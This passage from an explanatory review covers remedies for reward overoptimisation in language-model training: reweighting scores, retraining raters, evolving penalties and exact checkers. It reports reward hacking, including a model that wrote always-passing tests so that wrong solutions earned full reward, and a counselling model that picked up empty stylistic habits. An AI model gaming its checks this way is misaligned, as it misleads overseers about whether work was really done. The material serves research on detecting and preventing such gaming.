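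Yuan and colleagues adjust the weights without looking for caps. They give each score a priority Uᵢ, which is higher if the score lags behind the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving. With K scores, the weight of each is K × Uᵢ / ΣUⱼ, so the weights always average 1. Across three sets of mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model answered 56% correctly before training, 38% after training with equal weights and 61% after training with adjusted weights. Compliance with the format was 70% with adjusted weights and 94% with equal weights.

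This method needs no human labels during training, but it assumes that a lagging score deserves more attention. That was true here because answering correctly was both the hardest and the most important part. If the lagging score came from an unreliable classifier, the method would push the policy towards that classifier's mistakes, whereas a well-placed cap would limit the damage.

### Retraining the rater

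Developers can also collect new labels on the optimised policy's outputs to retrain the reward model. Wolf and colleagues used 1,000 instructions in each of their four rounds. With human raters at the AlpacaFarm price, one comparison per instruction would cost about $1,200 in total, not counting the computation to retrain both models each round.

Pooling the labels from every round worked best, especially at divergences of 50 to 200 nats. Part of the benefit came from having more data. A reward model trained only on the latest round's labels kept the gold score above zero at divergences where it had become negative with the first round's model. Both models were trained on the same number of labels, so using newer labels must have helped too. Averaging the scores of all the rounds' reward models did no better than using the latest model alone.

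Restarting each round from the original policy gave the best results. This discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds, but the reward model still benefits from the labels. No design eliminated overoptimisation.

Retraining only on fresh outputs can also damage a rater that was working well. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied tasks in which an output has to meet two requirements, each scored by a separate checker. In school mathematics, for example, an answer has to be correct and in the right format. They measured how often the format checker scored a fully successful answer above a failed one. Training raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 42% to 98%, and this measure fell from 0.92 to 0.51, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

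The checker still detected nearly all badly formatted answers, but 96% of the remaining failures were well-formatted wrong answers, which a format checker cannot detect. If a share q of failures is well formatted, even a perfect format checker scores only 1 − q/2, which is 0.52 in this case.

A developer who misread the low figure might retrain the checker on the new outputs, which contain hardly any badly formatted answers to learn from. In a test with heart recordings, retraining a checker on overall success made it worse at checking its own requirement in every comparison, and more of the selected outputs then violated that requirement. Keeping old failures in the training data prevented this, which is another reason to pool labels from every round.

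New data can also correct a reward model's known faults without preventing new ones. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reply to counselling patients, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The reward rose throughout, but the model's score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, rose and then fell. By the end, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay". The team added about 15,000 pairs, in which replies with such habits were marked as worse, to the reward model's original 30,000 and trained the counselling model again. Its MindEval score still fell, and most of the bad habits were new ones.

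The reward model's accuracy on ordinary test pairs barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, so that test could not have predicted the outcome. However, people had not labelled the new pairs. The preferred replies showed none of the known habits and already had high scores from the old reward model, so any other errors in those scores could carry over. Fresh judgements from psychologists might have worked better.

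Baldo's team had more success with penalties that change during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent replies and their scores and describes a habit that the reward model seems to encourage. Another model then checks each new reply for the habits on the list. The reward becomes

reward model's score − 0.5 × number of listed habits in the reply.

The method drops a penalty once the habit disappears. It raised the MindEval score at the end of training from 3.39 to 3.84, and a creative-writing score from 56.0 to 60.8. The model that wrote the penalties also graded MindEval, which could have favoured the method. A different grader found a similar gain (from 3.59 to 4.05), but no people judged the replies.

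Without penalties, the MindEval score peaked at 3.69, so stopping at that point would have achieved two-thirds of the gain. The penalties also can't prevent a habit from appearing, because the language model has to detect it in several replies first. It might never detect a subtler fault, such as bad advice in a confident tone.

### Exact checkers

In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the learned rater with a program that checks the result and rewards a pass with 1 and a failure with 0. Such a checker has no learned bias towards a particular length or tone, and Baldo and colleagues note that developers can optimise against exact checks for much longer than against preference models. In large part for this reason, developers now use a growing share of their training compute for reinforcement learning.

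Even an exact checker measures only what its rule covers. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of reward hacking, note that rewarding only the final answer gives the same credit to a valid derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning. The difference matters to a student who wants to learn the method, though it may not to someone who needs only the answer. METR's maintainers similarly rejected code that had passed its tests.

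A model may also find a way to pass the check without doing the task. In an experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), the grader called a test function that the model could write, and an empty test earned the same reward as a correct solution. After reinforcement learning, up to 49.8% of responses combined a wrong solution with a test that always passed. A regularisation method greatly reduced the number of such responses while keeping the gain in accuracy. A developer could also close this loophole by running tests that the model cannot change, but would have to notice it first, and Anthropic's earlier checks had missed some loopholes of this kind.

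Many tasks have no exact check. No program can determine whether a counselling reply is kind or a story is moving. Adding exact checks for the measurable parts can make the results worse, as it did when Yuan's model learned format and length instead of mathematics.

### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | Extra computation | Extra human labels | Definition of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Very little | A few hundred per check | No change |
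| χ² penalty | A second network for multi-step tasks | Enough to estimate the correlation, including on rare outputs | No change |
| Ensemble | Several scores per output, and ideally several pretrained models | None | No change |
| Caps | Several preparatory runs | Judgements at many points in those runs | A separate score for each quality |
| Retraining | A new reward model and policy each round | About 1,000 per round in Wolf's design | No change |
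| Changing penalties | A check of every output | None | A list of unwanted habits, written by a model |
| Exact checker | Usually little | None | A rule that settles every case |

Remedies that need only more computation are the easiest to adopt, but they depend on other models to detect errors that the first one missed. Ensembles fail when all their members share an error, and changing penalties fail when the model that writes them cannot detect a fault. Human labels can reveal such errors if people are able to recognise them.

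A developer who can collect only a few hundred labels should probably use them to decide when to stop optimising. Retraining the reward model takes more labels, and people would still need to check whether the new model had led to a better policy.
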